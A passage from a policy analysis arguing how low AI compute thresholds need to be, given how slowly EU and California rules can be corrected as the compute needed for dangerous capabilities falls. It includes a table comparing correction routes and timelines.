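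"Most of Silicon Valley" also looks like an exaggeration, at least for this decade. By June 2025, 12 developers had made the 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, an average of nearly three each. At the same ratio, the 165 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast would come from about 60 developers worldwide. Sacks did say "eventually", and a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year, but a second test based on company size could exempt most of the small ones. If Congress copied California's revenue test, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from the main duties however much compute it used.

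That exemption would bring back the problem of a well-funded start-up with no product. Exempting small companies could satisfy Sacks, but the draft would then not cover every developer able to train a dangerous model. A reasonable compromise would be to require small companies above 10^25 operations to notify the government and share basic test results, and to reserve audits for large companies.

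Some safety advocates attacked the draft for the opposite reason, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The threshold is only part of the dispute, because even a low one achieves little if officials can't act on what they learn.

### How correction compares with change

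California had published recommendations within 120 days of OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for a government. The Legislature returned on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move fast on incident reporting and shutdown powers. But an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after the disclosure. At Ho's rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 28 in that time.

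The same calculation works for each way to correct the rules. The times below are rough and assume that the European Commission needs six months to draft a change before the three-month objection period, that a California regulation would take nine months, and that an urgent bill would take four.

| Means of correction | Who acts | Time | Fall in compute needed, at 3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
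|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold change | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 9 months | 2.3 times | 5.6 times |
| SB 53 review, if evidence arrives a month before the report | Department of Technology, then Legislature | 13 months | 3.3 times | 12 times |
| SB 53 review, if evidence arrives a month after the report | Same | 23 months | 8.2 times | 83 times |
| Urgent California bill | Two-thirds of legislators, and the governor | 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
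| Regulation under the power removed from SB 53 | Attorney General | 9 months | 2.3 times | 5.6 times |

California's ordinary route is too slow if Ho is right. Suppose a leading model shows a dangerous capability in February 2027, just after the first annual report. The next report is due in January 2028, and a law based on it would take effect in January 2029. The 10^26 FLOP threshold would still cover new models with that capability by then only if the capability had initially required at least about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times what the largest current models are thought to use. Any dangerous capability that appeared in a model of today's size could therefore fall below the threshold before the new law took effect.

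At the slower rate of 3 times a year, the capability would need only about 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The threshold would still cover a capability that initially required one of the largest training runs, but not one that first appeared in a smaller model.

A lower threshold makes up for slow correction. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, each required starting figure would also be ten times lower, at about 8 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's number. Legislators who don't want to let officials adjust a threshold should set it low enough to last until the next law.

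The alternative is to update the rules more often. Focal News reports that Senator Becker's bill would have state officials revise its limits on self-improving AI every quarter. If an agency could revise the compute threshold that often, the threshold would usually be off by less than a factor of two, even at Ho's rate. Developers would find it harder to plan, because a training run can last longer than a quarter, but a rule could apply each new threshold only to runs that start after it is set.

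The EU is formally better placed to correct its rules. Its threshold is already at 10^25, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. But officials must also be willing to use that power. The advice the Commission received in 2025 was to raise the threshold, and lowering it would bring in more companies while industry groups are complaining about the burden. American officials faced similar pressure over computer exports, and every time they changed the limit on computer speed, they raised it.

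These comparisons all assume that somebody notices the problem on the first day. The recent reforms in California started when they did only because Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it, five days before OpenAI explained where it came from. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, victims might find no trace of it until people fell ill.
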